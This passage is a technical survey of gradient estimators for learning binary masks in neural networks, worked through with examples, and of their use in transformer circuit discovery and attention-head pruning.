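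The starting logit causes another problem when the model is already trained. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) applies the method to the weights of frozen transformers and starts every mask logit at 0, so every gate begins at 0.5. If a mask halves both the query and key weights of an attention head, its attention scores fall to about a quarter of their normal size. The first gradients are then computed on a badly distorted model.

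Starting with the gates almost fully open would avoid this, but the gates would then barely change during training. A gate of 0.99 at τ = 1 has a mask logit of 4.6, where the derivative is 0.01. The derivative falls to 0.0002 when 1/τ reaches 2, after 13% of training. A hard-concrete gate that starts mostly open still occasionally samples a low value, but a continuous sparsification gate isn't sampled, so a start that preserves the model's behaviour also leaves little gradient for choosing components.

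## How biased and how noisy is each gradient?

Continuous sparsification uses the exact gradient of a softened objective. The other relaxations estimate a gradient using random draws, a substitute derivative, or both. We can compare all of these gradients with that of the Bernoulli objective, in which each gate is 1 with keep probability p and 0 otherwise, because the Bernoulli gradient has a simple exact formula.

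### The exact gradient

Split the expected loss according to the state of gate k:

E[L] = pₖ·E[L | zₖ = 1] + (1 − pₖ)·E[L | zₖ = 0]

The gates are independent, so neither of the two averages depends on pₖ. Differentiating gives

∂E[L]/∂pₖ = E[L | zₖ = 1] − E[L | zₖ = 0]

The gradient of the expected loss with respect to pₖ, the probability of keeping component k, is the expected loss with the component kept minus the expected loss with it removed, with the other gates sampled as usual. An L0 penalty with weight λ adds λ to this gradient. The gradient with respect to the mask logit is the total multiplied by pₖ(1 − pₖ).

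If every other keep probability is 1, the formula gives the effect of removing one component from the full model, which Michel and colleagues measured for each attention head. As training closes other gates, the same formula gives what the component contributes to the smaller networks that remain.

Computing this gradient directly takes a lot of computation. Li and Janson count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A forward pass with one sampled mask gives one of the two losses for every edge, but the other loss takes a separate forward pass per edge, so a single mask requires about 32,500 passes. The estimators in this section are all meant to replace those passes with one or a few.

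Most of these methods use the slope of the loss at gate values between 0 and 1, although the exact gradient depends only on the losses of binary masks. Silva (2023), in *What to do when your discrete optimization is the size of a neural network?*, points out that this is risky because two functions that agree on every binary mask, and so pose the same selection problem, can have slopes of opposite sign between the binary values. Among all functions that agree on the binary masks, only the Bernoulli objective is a straight line in each gate when the others are fixed, and a real network's loss generally differs from it between the binary values.

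### One gate that should close

Suppose a component contributes (z − 0.4)² to the loss and there is no penalty. The loss is 0.16 with the gate closed and 0.36 with it open, so the exact gradient with respect to p is 0.20 at every p, and the gate should close. Li and Janson note that adding an edge to a circuit can raise its loss, so such components can occur in practice.

The slope of this loss is 2z − 0.8, which is negative whenever z is below 0.4. Gradient descent therefore opens a nearly closed gate, moving z toward 0.4, where the loss is 0, even though the final mask is binary and cannot use that value.

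The slopes do contain the right answer if one averages them evenly over the whole range:

L(1) − L(0) = ∫₀¹ L′(z) dz

Here the slope rises steadily from −0.8 to 1.2 and averages 0.20. Most relaxations also average slopes, but they weight some gate values more than others, which causes their bias.

For each estimator, the table gives the average and standard deviation of a single gradient estimate on this gate. The gradient is taken with respect to p, and equals the gradient with respect to the mask logit divided by p(1 − p). For the deterministic gate, p is the gate's value. The last column shows where p settles if training follows the average gradient.

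| Estimator | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.05 | p settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| REINFORCE | 0.20 ± 0.52 | 0.20 ± 1.61 | 0 |
| Deterministic sigmoid at fixed τ | 0.20 ± 0 | −0.70 ± 0 | 0.40 |
| Straight-through on a Bernoulli sample | 0.20 ± 1.00 | −0.70 ± 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Rounded Gumbel-sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.13 ± 0.73 | −0.85 ± 1.75 | 0.37 |
| Soft Gumbel-sigmoid, τ = 2/3 | 0.16 ± 0.40 | −0.35 ± 1.00 | 0.25 |
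| Soft Gumbel-sigmoid, τ = 0.1 | 0.20 ± 1.24 | 0.11 ± 2.80 | 0 |
| Hard-concrete, usual settings | 0.17 ± 0.55 | −0.19 ± 1.36 | 0.23 |
| Slope at a uniformly random gate value | 0.20 ± 0.58 | 0.20 ± 0.58 | 0 |

At p = 0.5, every estimator's average gradient has the right sign. At p = 0.05, five of the eight push the gate open on average, even though it should close.

### Slopes at the ends of the range

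The deterministic sigmoid uses the slope at a single point, so it stops at the minimum of the soft loss, z = 0.4. A straight-through gate on a Bernoulli sample uses only the slopes at 0 and 1. Shekhovtsov (2021), in *Bias-Variance Tradeoffs in Single-Sample Binary Gradient Estimators*, gives its average and variance:

average = (1 − p)·L′(0) + p·L′(1)

variance = p(1 − p)·(L′(1) − L′(0))²

In the example, the average is −0.8(1 − p) + 1.2p = 2p − 0.8, which is zero at p = 0.4. If the loss is linear in the gate, the slopes at both ends equal L(1) − L(0), so the estimator has no bias and sampling the gate adds no noise. Shekhovtsov cites evidence that networks with more units per layer behave more like this, at least early in training. But that evidence comes from networks with random binary units and may not apply to removing a whole attention head.

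All the settled values in the table are below 0.5, so a final threshold of 0.5 would correctly remove the component. For straight-through gates, this threshold gives the correct result for every quadratic loss that curves upwards, because the keep probability settles at the minimum of the curve, which is below 0.5 exactly when the closed gate has the lower loss.

With other loss curves, the threshold can give the wrong answer. Suppose the component contributes (1 − z)⁴ to the loss and λ is 1.5. Removing the component raises the loss by 1 but lowers the penalty by 1.5, so it should be removed. The slope of the loss is −4 at z = 0 and 0 at z = 1, so the average straight-through gradient is −4(1 − p) + 1.5. This is zero at p = 0.625, which is above the threshold, so the component is kept.

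Shekhovtsov also analyses a correction called DARN, named after the deep autoregressive networks its inventors derived it for. For a gate that is 0 or 1, DARN divides the straight-through slope by twice the probability of the value drawn. Rare values then count for more, and the average becomes (L′(0) + L′(1))/2 for any p. This equals the exact gradient for every quadratic loss, including the 0.20 in the example. But the standard deviation at p = 0.05 rises from 0.44 to 2.71, because the gate is open in only one draw in twenty and each of those draws gives a gradient of 12. Multiplying by p(1 − p) to get the gradient with respect to the logit keeps the variance bounded. For (1 − z)⁴ with λ = 1.5, DARN does worse than plain straight-through. Its average is −0.5 when the exact gradient is 0.5, so it opens the gate completely.

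In an experiment on a generative model of handwritten digits, DARN accumulated much less bias than straight-through gradients but overfitted more. Shekhovtsov trained with each estimator for 5,000 epochs, then switched to an unbiased estimator that averages ten samples. After the switch, the model that started with straight-through gradients had better final training and test results. Starting with a biased estimator that needs little compute and finishing with an unbiased one might also work for masks, although the experiment did not involve any.

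### Slopes weighted by random noise

For a soft Gumbel-sigmoid gate, the average gradient with respect to the mask logit is

∫₀¹ L′(s)·f(τ·log(s/(1 − s)) − ℓ) ds

where f is the density of the logistic noise, f(x) = sigmoid(x)·(1 − sigmoid(x)). The formula follows from changing the variable of integration from the noise to the gate value s. The exact gradient has the same form, but with the constant weight p(1 − p), which is f(−ℓ), for every s. Lowering the temperature makes the actual weights more even.

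At p = 0.05 and τ = 2/3, a slope at s = 0.1 counts 3.2 times as much as it should, and one at s = 0.9 counts a quarter as much. The negative slopes near zero dominate, and the average has the wrong sign. At τ = 0.1 the same two factors are 1.2 and 0.82, which is even enough for the average to be positive. For a nearly closed gate and τ below 1, the integral comes to approximately

p·(0.2 − τ)·πτ/sin(πτ)

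On this loss, the average gradient keeps pushing a nearly closed gate down only if τ is below 0.2. At the commonly used τ = 2/3, the gate settles at p = 0.25 instead of closing.

Lower temperatures also increase the noise. Shekhovtsov proves that, as τ approaches 0, the bias shrinks in proportion to τ while the variance grows in proportion to 1/τ. In the example, the leading term of the bias is τ(2p − 1) and the variance is roughly 0.04/(p(1 − p)τ). At τ = 0.1, the soft gate is noisier than REINFORCE at both values of p in the table. The small losses in this example favor REINFORCE. Adding 10 to the loss leaves the soft gate's gradient unchanged but raises REINFORCE's standard deviation at p = 0.5 from 0.52 to 20.5.

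*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) measured the bias and noise of gradient estimates in simulations that make repeated random choices. At τ = 1, the estimates were close together, but their average drifted further from the true gradient as the simulation went on. A mask's entries are all sampled at once, so its errors do not build up in this way.

However, Shekhovtsov stresses that a relaxed gate can also bias the gradients of other gates and of any weights still in training, because the whole forward pass uses the relaxed values.

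Hard-concrete gates use the same formula, but stretching and clipping change the weights. At p = 0.05, slopes near a closed gate get 3.5 times the weight they should, and slopes near an open gate get 0.22 times the weight they should. The gradient is less biased than the soft gate's at the same temperature, but it is noisier because many draws are clipped and contribute nothing.

### Rounded samples and low temperatures

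The gradient through a rounded Gumbel-sigmoid gate is the slope of the loss at 0 or 1 multiplied by the slope of the soft sample. Jang and colleagues argue that this should reduce variance compared with plain straight-through gradients, whose backward pass does not depend on the particular sample. In the example, the standard deviation falls from 1.00 to 0.73 at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.05 it rises from 0.44 to 1.75 and the bias also gets worse.

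*Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, traces the leading bias of this estimator to the difference between the hard and soft samples. Lowering the temperature τ reduces that difference. As τ approaches 0, the soft slope is large only near the threshold, with half of it on each side. The two end slopes then get equal weight on average, as they do with DARN, so the bias disappears for quadratic losses. However, the variance again grows as 1/τ.

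Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2021), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, remove part of this noise. Many values of the sampled noise produce the same binary gate but different soft slopes. Their method keeps the binary sample, draws several noise values consistent with it and averages the resulting soft slopes. The network runs only once because the binary gate doesn't change. With complete averaging, the standard deviation in the example at p = 0.05 falls from 1.75 to 1.30. The average gradient stays at −0.85, so the gate still settles at 0.37. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness, that straight-through estimators are not known to be unbiased for the gradient of any objective.

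Very low temperatures can also change which estimator a program uses. Shekhovtsov examined BayesBiNN, a method for training networks with binary weights, for which good results had been reported with Gumbel noise at τ = 10⁻¹⁰. Almost every gradient should be zero at that temperature, but the published code added a constant of 10⁻¹⁰ as a safeguard when calculating the slope. The constant was larger than the slope itself, so the program in effect trained with a deterministic threshold and straight-through gradients. Code for learning masks often contains similar safeguards, so a successful run at a very low temperature is weak evidence that the stated estimator works there.

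### REINFORCE and control variates

REINFORCE's estimate of the gradient in p is L(1)/p when the gate is open and −L(0)/(1 − p) when it is closed. Its expected value is the true gradient, L(1) − L(0), so it is unbiased for any loss. At p = 0.05 in the example, the two values are 7.2 and −0.17. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true gradient takes about 680 draws at p = 0.5 and 6,400 at p = 0.05.

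A baseline is the simplest control variate, a quantity that one subtracts to reduce noise because its effect on the average is known. A constant baseline has no effect on the average, because the multipliers 1/p and −1/(1 − p) average to zero. Using the expected loss as the baseline, 0.17 at p = 0.05, cuts the standard deviation from 1.61 to 0.83. The ideal baseline for a single gate is

b = (1 − p)·L(1) + p·L(0)

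At p = 0.05 this baseline is 0.35, and both outcomes then give a gradient estimate of exactly 0.20. But calculating it requires knowing both losses, and their difference is the gradient. The survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) also finds that control variates greatly reduce variance on simple test functions.

A baseline cannot remove the noise from other gates, which is why Li and Janson found REINFORCE-style estimates poor for circuits. Suppose the other gates give the loss a standard deviation of 0.1, while one edge changes the loss by 0.001. Even after subtracting the expected loss, the gradient estimate for that edge at p = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Reducing the standard error to 0.001, the size of the effect, takes 40,000 draws.

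A control variate can also vary with the draw, as in REBAR (Tucker et al., 2017), which uses a relaxed version of the loss. REBAR subtracts the relaxed loss inside REINFORCE and adds back a gradient computed through the relaxed gate, so the result remains unbiased. The closer the relaxed loss is to the binary one, the more noise cancels, but each estimate requires extra runs of the network.

### Is a small bias worth less noise?

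*Path Sample-Analytic Gradient Estimators for Stochastic Binary Networks* (2020) argues for accepting some bias if it reduces the variance enough, and compares estimators by mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In the example at p = 0.05, straight-through gradients have a lower mean squared error than REINFORCE (1.00 against 2.58), even though they move the gate in the wrong direction.

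The ranking changes when training combines many estimates. After averaging 100 draws, the error is 0.81 for straight-through and 0.03 for REINFORCE, because averaging reduces noise but not bias. Training a mask takes thousands of small steps, which partly average out the noise, so the error of a single draw can make a biased estimator look better than it is. But an estimator as noisy as REINFORCE is with thousands of edges may need an impractical number of steps.

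Newer work looks for better compromises between bias and noise. ReinMax (Liu et al., 2023) modifies straight-through gradients so that they are exact on average for quadratic losses, as DARN is for binary variables. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) seeks estimators with lower variance. In *Generalized and Optimal Straight-Through Estimators* (2026), Hooper and Shekhovtsov define a general class of straight-through methods and choose new ones by minimising variance. They state that these are provably better than existing biased estimators. Both 2026 papers concern discrete random variables in general, so their benefits for masks over a trained network remain to be tested.

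### Uniform gradient sampling

The last row of the table comes from the method that Li and Janson designed for finding circuits, which they call uniform gradient sampling. If u is uniformly random between 0 and 1, then

E[L′(u)] = ∫₀¹ L′(u) du = L(1) − L(0)

The slope at a uniformly random gate value is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss difference, for any loss that changes smoothly as the gate goes from 0 to 1. This also holds with many gates, as long as only one is sampled uniformly and the others are sampled as 0 or 1. Averaging over the other gates then gives the exact Bernoulli gradient.

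Estimating one gate at a time would again take a separate pass for each edge, so the practical method estimates many together. For an edge with keep probability p, it sets w = p(1 − p) and draws the gate as follows:

- a uniform value between 0 and 1 with probability w;
- exactly 1 with probability p − w/2;
- exactly 0 with probability 1 − p − w/2.

At p = 0.5, a gate is partly open in 25% of draws, and the rest are split equally between fully open and fully closed. At p = 0.05, it is partly open in 4.75% of draws, fully open in 2.6% and fully closed in 92.6%. The average gate value is p in every case.

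One training step works like this:

1. Take five inputs and draw twelve masks for each, giving a batch of 60.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards on the whole batch.
3. For each edge, average the slope of the loss over only those draws in which its gate was partly open.
4. Add the gradient of the sparsity penalty, convert the result to a gradient for the mask logit, and update the logit with Adam.

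An edge with p = 0.5 receives about 15 useful draws per batch, which would reduce the standard deviation in the single-gate example from 0.58 to 0.15. An edge with p = 0.05 receives about three, and none in 5% of batches. Having fewer draws makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

### Where the estimate is still approximate

The identity requires all the other gates to be binary, but in practice some are partly open. This causes no bias if the loss is linear in each of the other gates, because each gate still has the right average, but it can cause bias for other losses. Suppose the slope for edge A is −z_B², where B is another edge with p = 0.5. If B's gate is binary, the average slope is −0.50. Uniform gradient sampling gives −0.46, since the average of z_B² is 0.375 + 0.25/3. A hard-concrete gate with a logit of 0 gives −0.40.

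The number of partly open gates therefore matters. Li and Janson start every logit at 1, where p = 0.73, so about 20% of the gates, or 6,400 edges in GPT-2 small, are partly open in each draw. Hard-concrete gates with the same logit and the usual settings would be partly open in 58% of draws. As keep probabilities approach 0 or 1, partly open gates become rare, and so does the interference between them.

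The choice of w balances the two errors. Making one gate partly open more often gives it more useful draws, which lowers the variance of its own gradient in proportion to 1/w. It also disturbs the estimates for every other edge, at a cost that Li and Janson assume to be proportional to w. Minimising the total squared error under that assumption gives

w ∝ p(1 − p)·√V

where V is the variance of the slope from a single draw. They tried including √V, found no improvement and left it out.

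Shekhovtsov describes a 2020 estimator by Pervez and colleagues that already used the basic idea, for variables that are −1 or 1. It draws one of these values, then takes the slope at a random point between 0 and that value. For a single variable, the estimator is exact on average, but it too becomes biased when other variables take in-between values. As a compromise, Pervez and colleagues proposed sampling only points closer to −1 and 1.

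### The test on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson compared uniform gradient sampling with three other methods on GPT-2 small. Hard-concrete sampling trains a hard-concrete gate for each edge. ACDC, the method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, goes through the edges in turn and removes each one if doing so increases the loss by less than a set amount. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of removing each edge individually, then keeps the edges with the largest estimated effects.

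The two test tasks were indirect object identification (the name-completion task from their ablation experiment) and completing a range of years with a later year. Each circuit's loss was its KL divergence from the full model. Uniform gradient sampling had the lowest loss at any given number of edges, on both tasks and with mean, resample, counterfactual and optimal ablation.

With counterfactual ablation on indirect object identification, it found a circuit of 385 edges, about 1.2% of the total, with a KL divergence of 0.220. That is 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss, which implies that ACDC needed about 800. Among circuits with a similar number of edges, its loss was 48% lower than ACDC's best.

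Li and Janson also compared circuits found by uniform gradient sampling with random circuits of similar size. On the same task, random circuits with 400 to 500 edges had an average KL divergence of 4.264, compared with 0.191 for a circuit from uniform gradient sampling. On the year task, with 200 to 300 edges, the averages were 1.785 for random circuits and 0.021 for uniform gradient sampling. The method clearly selects edges that matter together, but this comparison does not show that its circuits are the best possible.

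The comparison with ACDC provides little evidence about gradient error. ACDC makes irreversible decisions one at a time, while uniform gradient sampling adjusts all the gates together, and this difference alone could explain much of the gap. Edge attribution patching also differs from uniform gradient sampling, because it scores edges one at a time in the full model and so cannot account for redundancy.

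Hard-concrete sampling is the closest comparison to uniform gradient sampling. Both methods train one logit per edge, use the same sparsity penalty and remove edges that no longer connect to both the input and the output. Uniform gradient sampling does better throughout Li and Janson's curves of loss against circuit size. They also tested Edge Pruning, Bhaskar and colleagues' hard-concrete method, in the settings its developers had used. Despite its extra implementation details, it did no better than Li and Janson's own hard-concrete version, so a weak baseline is a less likely explanation for the difference.

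They suggest that hard-concrete gates find good circuits mainly because sampling slopes at partly open values roughly approximates the uniform average, rather than because of the L0 penalty. The weighting formula supports the first part of this explanation, since it shows that hard-concrete gates average slopes over the whole range, though unevenly. The penalty is still needed to make the circuit small.

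Even in this comparison, the two methods differ in several ways. Uniform gradient sampling weights slopes more evenly, which affects bias; leaves fewer gates partly open, which mainly affects the bias that gates cause in each other; and averages each edge's gradient over only the draws that carry information, which affects the size and noise of the updates. The two methods also reached different stages of convergence. After 10,000 batches, many hard-concrete logits were still near 0, while all but a few of the logits in uniform gradient sampling had become strongly positive or negative.

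Biased gradients could leave hard-concrete logits near 0, as they do for the single gate above, but slow training could do the same. Gallego-Posada and colleagues found that a learning rate that is too low stops hard-concrete gates from separating. Li and Janson used rates between 0.01 and 0.15. An experiment to isolate the effect of bias would have to change only the distribution of gate values and tune the learning rate separately for each method.

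The advantage over edge attribution patching may also depend on the model and task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods for locating circuits on *MIB*, a benchmark with several language models and four tasks. Attribution methods and methods that optimise masks both did better than the other methods, so gradient estimates for single edges can be competitive.

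## Why did attention-head pruning adopt sampled gates?

By 2019, researchers knew that trained transformers could work without many of their attention heads, but deciding which heads they could remove together was harder. They turned to sampled gates because these let them adjust all the heads at once and still finish with each head either on or off.

### Scoring heads one at a time

Michel and colleagues did not train any gates. Besides removing heads individually, they gave each head a score:

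I = E|∂L/∂z|

A head's score is the average absolute value, over many inputs, of the slope of the loss with respect to the head's gate. Scoring every head on a batch takes one forward and one backward pass. The absolute value is crucial because a head can help on some inputs and hurt on others, and these effects would otherwise cancel.

They then removed heads a tenth of the total at a time, starting with the lowest-scoring. BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could lose about 40% of its heads without much harm, twice the share that the translation model could lose. Ranking the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone worked less well.

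Neither ranking accounts for heads that can replace each other. In the earlier pair of interchangeable heads, the loss is (1 − z_A)(1 − z_B), so both slopes are 0 while both gates are open, and both heads are among the first pruned. Pruning them in the same step raises the loss from 0 to 1. Recomputing the scores after each step helps only if the step removes just one of them, say A, because B's score then rises from 0 to 1 and B is kept.

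Michel and colleagues also cut one layer at a time to its best head, leaving the others intact. This made little difference in most layers, but in the last layer of encoder-decoder attention, which gives the decoder access to the encoded sentence, it lowered BLEU by at least 13.5 points.

### One gate per head

Voita and colleagues started from a fully trained translation model and gave each of the 48 encoder heads a hard-concrete gate. They then trained all the gates and the encoder's weights together, keeping the decoder fixed, to minimize the translation loss plus λ times the expected number of non-zero gates. Repeating this with different values of λ produced models with different numbers of heads.

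The English-Russian model that kept ten heads and lost 0.15 BLEU was trained on WMT, a standard translation dataset. On film and television subtitles, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the unpruned model. The encoder has six layers, so at least two had no attention heads left and no longer passed information between positions.

Voita and colleagues wanted to switch unimportant heads off completely, and the L0 penalty suited that aim. The trained gates also ended up almost fully open or almost fully closed, so they could run the pruned model as an ordinary transformer with fewer heads. The penalty pushes gates toward 0 but does not push the remaining ones to 1. Voita and colleagues attribute the near-binary values to the sampling noise, which discourages values in between.

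Their other aim was to learn what the important heads do. They identified three roles:

- A positional head puts its largest attention weight on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time.
- A syntactic head finds a grammatical relation, such as a verb's subject, at least 10% more accurately than a guess based on the relation's most common distance.
- A rare-word head, which appeared in the first layer, points to the least frequent words in the sentence.

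A subtitle model with 17 remaining heads still had all of these roles, and positional and syntactic heads were the last to disappear.

Voita and colleagues then put gates on all 144 heads of the translation model, including the decoder's. With 58 heads left, the model scored 29.36 BLEU on WMT, against 29.6 for the full model. Training removed the encoder's self-attention heads first and kept more of the encoder-decoder heads. Michel and colleagues had also found encoder-decoder attention the most sensitive to pruning, so this pattern does not depend on sampled gates.

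### Why λ controls the number of heads only indirectly

λ does not directly set the number of components, and a small change in it can remove many at once, as Gallego-Posada and colleagues found for image classifiers. Suppose that going from 30 heads to 11 raises the loss by 0.001 for each head removed. Then it is best to keep all 30 at λ = 0.0009 but only 11 at λ = 0.0011.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan observed a similar jump in *Differentiable Subset Pruning of Transformer Heads* (2021) when they applied Voita and colleagues' method to BERT, which has 144 heads. Raising λ from 0.0009 to 0.0014 cut the number of remaining heads from 30 to 11. No value of λ, however small, kept more than 117 heads. A plausible reason is that some heads are useless or slightly harmful, so even a tiny penalty closes their gates.

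The number of heads also sometimes rose when λ increased. The best solution to the penalised objective never has more heads at a higher λ, so these increases probably come from training, for example from random draws or runs that settle on different masks.

### Sampling exactly K heads

Li and colleagues avoid the search for λ by fixing the number of heads, K, in advance. Their method, differentiable subset pruning, gives each head a trainable weight w and an importance of e^w. It extends the Gumbel-max trick by taking the K largest noisy scores instead of only the largest. This Gumbel-top-K trick is equivalent to drawing K heads one at a time without replacement, where each remaining head's chance of being drawn is proportional to its importance.

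Suppose heads A, B, C and D have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and K is 2. The probability of drawing A and then C is 4/10 × 2/6 = 0.133, and the probability of drawing C and then A is 2/10 × 4/8 = 0.1. The set {A, C} therefore comes up in 23% of draws. The most likely set, {A, B}, comes up in 37% of draws, and the least likely, {C, D}, comes up in 5%.

Choosing the largest scores still blocks the gradient, so Li and colleagues replace each choice with a softmax, which turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Let r be a head's noisy score. The relaxed draw works as follows:

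1. Compute a first set of shares, g⁽¹⁾ = softmax(r/τ).
2. Add log(1 − g⁽¹⁾) to each score. This lowers the score most for heads that already have a large share.
3. Compute a second set of shares from the new scores, and continue until there are K sets.
4. Add up each head's shares to get its gate.

With one particular draw of the noise, the example gives:

| Head | Weight w | Noise | Noisy score r | First share, τ = 1 | Second share, τ = 1 | Gate, τ = 1 | Gate, τ = 0.1 |
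|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.39 | 0.61 | 2.00 | 0.486 | 0.389 | 0.875 | 0.993 |
| B | 1.10 | −0.10 | 1.00 | 0.179 | 0.228 | 0.407 | 0.007 |
| C | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.295 | 0.323 | 0.618 | 1.000 |
| D | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.000 |

The noise raises C above B, so the draw selects A and C. The gates add up to 2 at both temperatures, so one gate can open only if others close, and no penalty is needed. The gates are soft at τ = 1 and almost binary at τ = 0.1.

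Li and colleagues also tested a straight-through variant, which uses a hard top-K choice in the forward pass and treats it as the identity in the backward pass. Without noise, the weights in the example select A and B. If the slopes of the loss with respect to the gates are −0.2, −0.1, −0.9 and 0, two steps at a learning rate of 0.5 raise B's weight to 1.20 and C's to 1.59, so C replaces B.

### How the methods compare

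Li and colleagues tested both versions against the two earlier methods on BERT. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. Two of the five methods prune a trained model with fixed weights. The other three train the weights and the gates together. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Heads left of 144 | Michel and colleagues, fixed weights | Subset pruning, fixed weights | Voita and colleagues, joint training | Straight-through top-K, joint training | Subset pruning, joint training |
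|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 84.2 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 84.0 |
| 48 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| 24 | 47.5 | 70.7 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 81.5 |
| 12 | 40.6 | 56.3 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 79.7 |
| 4 | 33.5 | 42.6 | 73.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

With fixed weights, the learned gates are far better than gradient scores when few heads remain, but no better at 48 heads or more. Among the jointly trained methods, the choice of gate hardly matters until fewer than 24 heads remain, at which point subset pruning has the highest accuracy.

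The three joint methods scored between 33.4 and 33.8 BLEU on a translation model pruned from 72 heads to 24. With four heads left, subset pruning scored 30.33, Voita and colleagues' method 29.09, and the straight-through version 25.45.

Small differences in these results are not reliable. The straight-through version scored 73.8% on BERT with 12 heads but 78.9% with 11, so results can vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the number of heads. The comparison may also disadvantage Voita and colleagues' method. Because λ could not produce the required numbers of heads, Li and colleagues added or removed a few by hand, so the final set differed from the one training produced.

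The gradient scores also did unusually badly on translation. Removing 12 of the 72 heads lowered BLEU to 11.18, whereas Michel and colleagues had removed about 20% of the heads of a larger model without noticeable harm. Michel and colleagues had also normalised the scores within each layer, a step that Li and colleagues do not mention in describing the method.

Subset pruning needs a temperature schedule to settle on a fixed set of heads. On BERT, the temperature τ falls from 1,000 to 10⁻⁸ over 25,000 steps. At the start the shares are nearly equal, so with K = 12 every gate is about 12/144, or 0.083. The selected set stopped changing after 14,000 steps, when τ was about 0.0007, and the remaining steps only fine-tuned the weights. Without this cooling, the set kept changing until the end of training.

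With K = 108, the set of selected heads never became fixed, even with cooling. About 92% of the selected heads stayed the same after 17,000 steps, and roughly nine places kept changing. When a model can keep most of its heads, the last few places probably make little difference to the loss. These figures measure stability within a run and do not show whether a second run would choose the same heads.

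### Do the surviving heads take over new work?

If the weights train along with the gates, a surviving head can learn to perform the function of a removed one. The remaining heads may then differ from those the original model relied on.

Voita and colleagues fixed the decoder, which kept the roles of pruned heads from moving there, but they saw roles move within the encoder. As the number of heads fell, some roles began to "drift", and positional heads also tracked grammatical relations. This weakens the evidence that specialised heads are the most important, because the roles of the surviving heads were identified after pruning. Some of those heads may have become specialised because others had been removed.

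Li and colleagues' results suggest how much this adaptation can contribute. With 12 heads left, subset pruning reached 79.7% on BERT when the weights could adapt and 56.3% when they could not. On translation, the scores were 32.74 and 3.80 BLEU. Part of the difference comes from shorter training, because the fixed-weight version trained its gates for only one epoch, while the joint version trained for three epochs on BERT and 60 on translation. But gaps this large make it unlikely that the 12 heads left in the jointly trained models could have performed as well before the weights adapted.

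Surviving heads also appear to keep some of their original importance. Before pruning, Voita and colleagues estimated each head's contribution using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network. The highest-ranked heads included many positional and syntactic ones. The team also trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models. With 58 heads, the model trained from scratch scored 28.95 BLEU, compared with 29.36 for the pruned model. The pruned model therefore benefited from what it had learned with all its heads, though the comparison doesn't show that each head kept its old role.

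*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) gives reasons for and against letting the remaining heads adjust when one is removed. Adjustment is reasonable because ordinary training does not prepare a model to work with a head missing, and because several heads may jointly represent one operation. But if the remaining heads change too much, they no longer correspond one-to-one with the original heads.

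This adjustment is useful for shrinking a model, but it is a reason to freeze the weights when explaining the original model.

### Recent head selection

Several recent methods still use sampled gates. In *Cache Me If You Can*, a gate of 1 gives a head access to the whole text, and a gate of 0 limits it to recent tokens and a few at the beginning, which saves memory. An earlier method, DuoAttention, learned continuous gates with an L1 penalty and then rounded the lowest ones to 0 and the rest to 1. *Cache Me If You Can* criticises this mismatch between continuous gates in training and binary gates in use, and replaces them with sampled hard-concrete gates. On recall tasks, the new method needed 12% less memory to retain at least 90% of the original performance. It also changed the loss and the training data, so the gain may not come from the gates.

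Liu and Chu keep the Gumbel noise, but their penalty discourages closing gates, whereas the usual penalty favors keeping a small set of heads. They reverse it because they are looking for heads whose removal stops a model from repeating its prompt. The main loss stops affecting the gates once the model assigns a higher probability to its natural answer than to the repeated text.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* drops the noise and applies a straight-through top-K choice, much like Li and colleagues' variant, to frozen language models. It looks for heads that affect whether a model reports a change researchers have made to its activations. One mask selects 32 heads to make such reports more likely, and a separate mask selects 32 to suppress them. Both had larger effects than random sets of 32 heads from the same layers. In the Llama model, the two masks shared 16 heads,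 twice the number expected by chance from 128 candidates.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, limit the loss instead of the number of heads. They use a deterministic threshold with straight-through gradients and minimise

max(0, L_gated − L_orig − log r) + λ·Σ sigmoid(ℓᵢ)

L_gated and L_orig are the losses with and without the mask, and r is the largest allowed ratio of the masked model's perplexity to the original model's. Perplexity is a standard measure of prediction error. The paper sets r to 1, so the first term penalises a mask only if it makes predictions worse.

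In GPT-2 XL, the trained mask removed 729 of 1,200 heads and lowered perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing the same number of heads at random raised it to 146.82. The number of training passages that the model reproduced word for word from a 16-token prompt fell from 5,590 to 315. A mask trained on passages from novels instead removed 558 heads and selected a different set. Both masks work on frozen weights, so these differences cannot come from heads changing function during fine-tuning.

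In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) use ordinary soft gates without trying to force them to 0 or 1. They first train the gates of frozen Llama 3 models without a penalty, then continue twice from the same point, once with a small penalty that favours open gates and once with a small penalty that favours closed ones. A head whose gate stays open both times helps with the task, one whose gate stays closed both times interferes with it, and one whose gate changes with the penalty is irrelevant.

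These labels varied widely between runs. In the smallest model, 72.1% of heads were labeled helpful for a grammar task in at least one of ten runs, but only 1.2% in all ten. The gates are not sampled and the weights do not change, so neither gate noise nor role migration can explain this variation. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little, each sufficient for the task.

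## Which relaxations did circuit search adopt, and for what reasons?

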